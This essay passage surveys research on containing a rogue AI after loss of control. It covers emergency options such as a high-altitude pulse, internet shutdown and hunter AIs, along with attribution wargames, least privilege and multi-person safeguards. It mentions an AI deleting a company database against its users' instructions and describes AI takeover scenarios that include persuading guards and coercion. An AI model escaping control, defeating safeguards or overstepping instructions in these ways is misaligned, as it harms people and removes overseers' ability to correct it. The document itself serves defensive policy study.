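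Timing may matter as much as the choice of measures. Containment should be easiest just after a capable AI has escaped, while it still depends on a few computers that people can identify. People could easily miss this period, since some of the 2026 incidents took months to come to light. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

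### Three last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what people could do if they did miss it. He works at RAND, an American policy research organization, and he assumes an AI that has spread around the world, threatens people on a large scale and can survive without human maintainers. He examines three measures that might have a global effect and that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

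The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding in space produces a burst of energy that can damage electronics on the ground. But the pulse is strong only over a relatively small area beneath the explosion. Vermeer estimates it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

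Nobody knows how much equipment such a pulse would disable, and the only practical way to find out is to set one off. Ordinary buildings weaken it, and the large computing centers, the main targets, may be particularly well shielded. Power lines are more exposed, so the attack might harm people more than the AI. It would also look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and other nuclear powers might retaliate. Vermeer thinks the attack could make sense only against a threat to the survival of the government or of humanity, and probably not even then.

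A second option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI could not spread further or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

- *Stopping the routing of traffic.* The internet consists of many separate networks that tell one another where to send data. The United States would need control of nearly all the biggest operators at the same moment, and many of them are foreign.
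- *Turning off the system of names.* Computers look up names such as those of websites in a directory, which ultimately depends on 13 root servers. Nine of the 12 organizations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would go on working for about a day.
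- *Disconnecting the cables.* There are more than 1,000 sites where networks connect to one another and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest sites and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. A complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it impossible in any useful amount of time.

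Any of these would interfere with banks, emergency services, factories and armed forces. A capable AI might still communicate in spite of them. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organize its removal without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other AI. He describes two kinds of program, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the hostile AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the hostile system and delete it. Both would have to be very good at breaking into computers.

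A hunter that people kept under tight control might be too restricted to win, and one with more freedom might become a second AI that nobody controlled. But a hunter could have one important advantage in computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centers, while the hostile AI might have only the computers it could seize. Gruetzemacher thinks such programs would be more useful for neutralization than for containment, because they could not cut off an AI's power or networks as quickly as people could.

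Vermeer thinks specialized AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative and concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He suggests using them together, with the pulse as a last resort, and says even this might not be enough.

His study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centers, and anything that would need long negotiations with other countries, so it doesn't settle whether people could win. He thinks that if governments had agreed on plans beforehand, they could act quickly in many places at once and do much less damage. He also assumes that the AI no longer needs human maintainers. An AI that still depended on people to repair its power stations and computers would be much easier to wear down.

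### Not knowing who is attacking

All of these measures require people to know that an AI is responsible. It was obvious in September 1939 whose army had crossed the Polish border, but investigators may take months to trace a cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how players handled this problem in four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour RAND exercise. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, took the parts of senior officials advising the American president.

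In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is behind them. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

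The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first few days might rule out the right response later.

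Attribution dominated the discussion, which isn't surprising because the designers had left the attacker unknown and asked the players how to deal with that. The conflict between the responses is more informative. The exercise may also have made attribution look easier than it is, because the players got a definite answer after a week. In the real attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until Hugging Face told it.

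The players thought some steps made sense whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the defences of essential services and military communications, isolate data centers that the attacker might have entered, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down only those. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, as well as communications that an AI could not have tampered with and a private channel to China set up in advance. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

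Many players thought an effective response to the AI might be nearly impossible. Their view is weak evidence about what would really happen, because the scenario specified in advance how far the AI had spread. The players' requests are better evidence of what governments lacked in 2025. Smith and colleagues plan further runs to test whether having such tools would help.

### Limiting what an AI can reach

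Governments can also reduce the danger before anyone loses control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, first try to define what governments should prepare for. They reviewed 130 publications and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then sorted such events into three degrees:

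- *Deviation* causes limited harm and is easy to stop. One example is an AI system that deleted a company's database after its users had told it to change nothing. The category covers damage below about $1.4 billion, a figure based on an American government threshold for a national-level event.
- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage and is hard to contain, but people can eventually contain it. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
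- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

Bounded and strict loss roughly match Gruetzemacher's costly and impossible cases. Stix and colleagues meant to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt, but they used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so their chart cannot distinguish a short disaster from a long one that does equal damage. They also left out scenarios in which people survive but lose power, because the outcome was too uncertain to price. Their analysis therefore omits a persistent adversary that keeps people alive but never lets them govern themselves.

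The practical advice from Stix and colleagues does not depend on these estimates. They recommend looking at three things that people control: where an organization uses an AI, what tools the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps choose targets. An AI might need to read a website but not post on it. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Stix and colleagues favour least privilege, and they would keep AI out of some roles altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

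Stix and colleagues expect these limits to weaken over time. Companies and armed forces will gain more by giving AI systems greater freedom, and more capable systems may persuade people to grant it. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if anything goes wrong. Perfect alignment would not remove this danger, since an ordinary malfunction could also cause a loss of control. For this reason, they also recommend testing before release, constant monitoring, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

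### Whether preparation could turn impossible cases into costly ones

Gruetzemacher hopes that preparation can let people defeat the AI, though with losses, in some cases where they otherwise could not. People would not need to outsmart a superintelligent AI if they relied on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, manufacturers could build robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorization from people. Power stations could have manual off-switches that no software can override, and restarting a station could require two people to be present.

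In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater explain the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to keep a message secret from an AI called AIvan. As AIvan becomes more capable, they add defences and finally use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. Without the key, the coded text fits every possible message of that length equally well, so no amount of computing can reveal which one Alice sent. Most everyday encryption is weaker because it relies on mathematical problems that are believed to be hard, and a clever enough AI might find a way to solve them.

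People are a weak point in any such system, because an AI might talk them into helping it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is never certain to work and that each attempt risks exposing the AI. They suggest requiring several people to approve important actions. If an AI had a 50% chance of persuading each of five guards, it would persuade all five only about 3% of the time. With a 90% chance for each guard, it would persuade all five 59% of the time. Both figures assume that success with one guard doesn't help with the next, which may be wrong if the guards share the same training or trust one another.

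*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the RAND report behind this argument. It points out that human attackers have already defeated several of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm, for instance, damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that was not connected to the internet. Upgrading the world's infrastructure could take years, while AI might improve much faster. There is also a vast amount to protect, including weapons, water supplies, food and self-driving cars. An AI might be able to win by killing 1% of people, about 80 million, and frightening the rest into submission. Safeguards designed for today's technology might also be useless against an AI that invented new weapons.

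These objections are strong reasons to doubt that hardening could give complete protection, but Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not promise that. They hope to make an attack harder and give people time to notice and respond. How useful that time is depends on whether people can then contain and remove the AI. The post's author still thinks hardening is worth trying, partly because it would also protect against people who used AI deliberately to seize power. One careful company aligning its own AI would not protect against them, since someone else could build or modify an AI without that alignment.

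Gruetzemacher recommends a second kind of preparation, which would make containment less harmful. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Governments could store food and medicines and build backup power systems so that people could survive a long shutdown. Leaders who knew the harm would be manageable would be more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher adds that this might deter a hostile AI, because the threat to cut it off would be more credible. Deterrence could still fail if the AI expected its developers to replace it soon and thought it had little to lose by attacking.

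He says such preparations are politically easier than slowing AI development or solving alignment. But he notes that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, and that it is unclear who could manage so large an effort. Building reserves requires less guessing about how an AI would attack than hardening infrastructure does. Reserves would let people keep their networks switched off for longer while they searched for the remaining copies, though this alone would not remove the AI.
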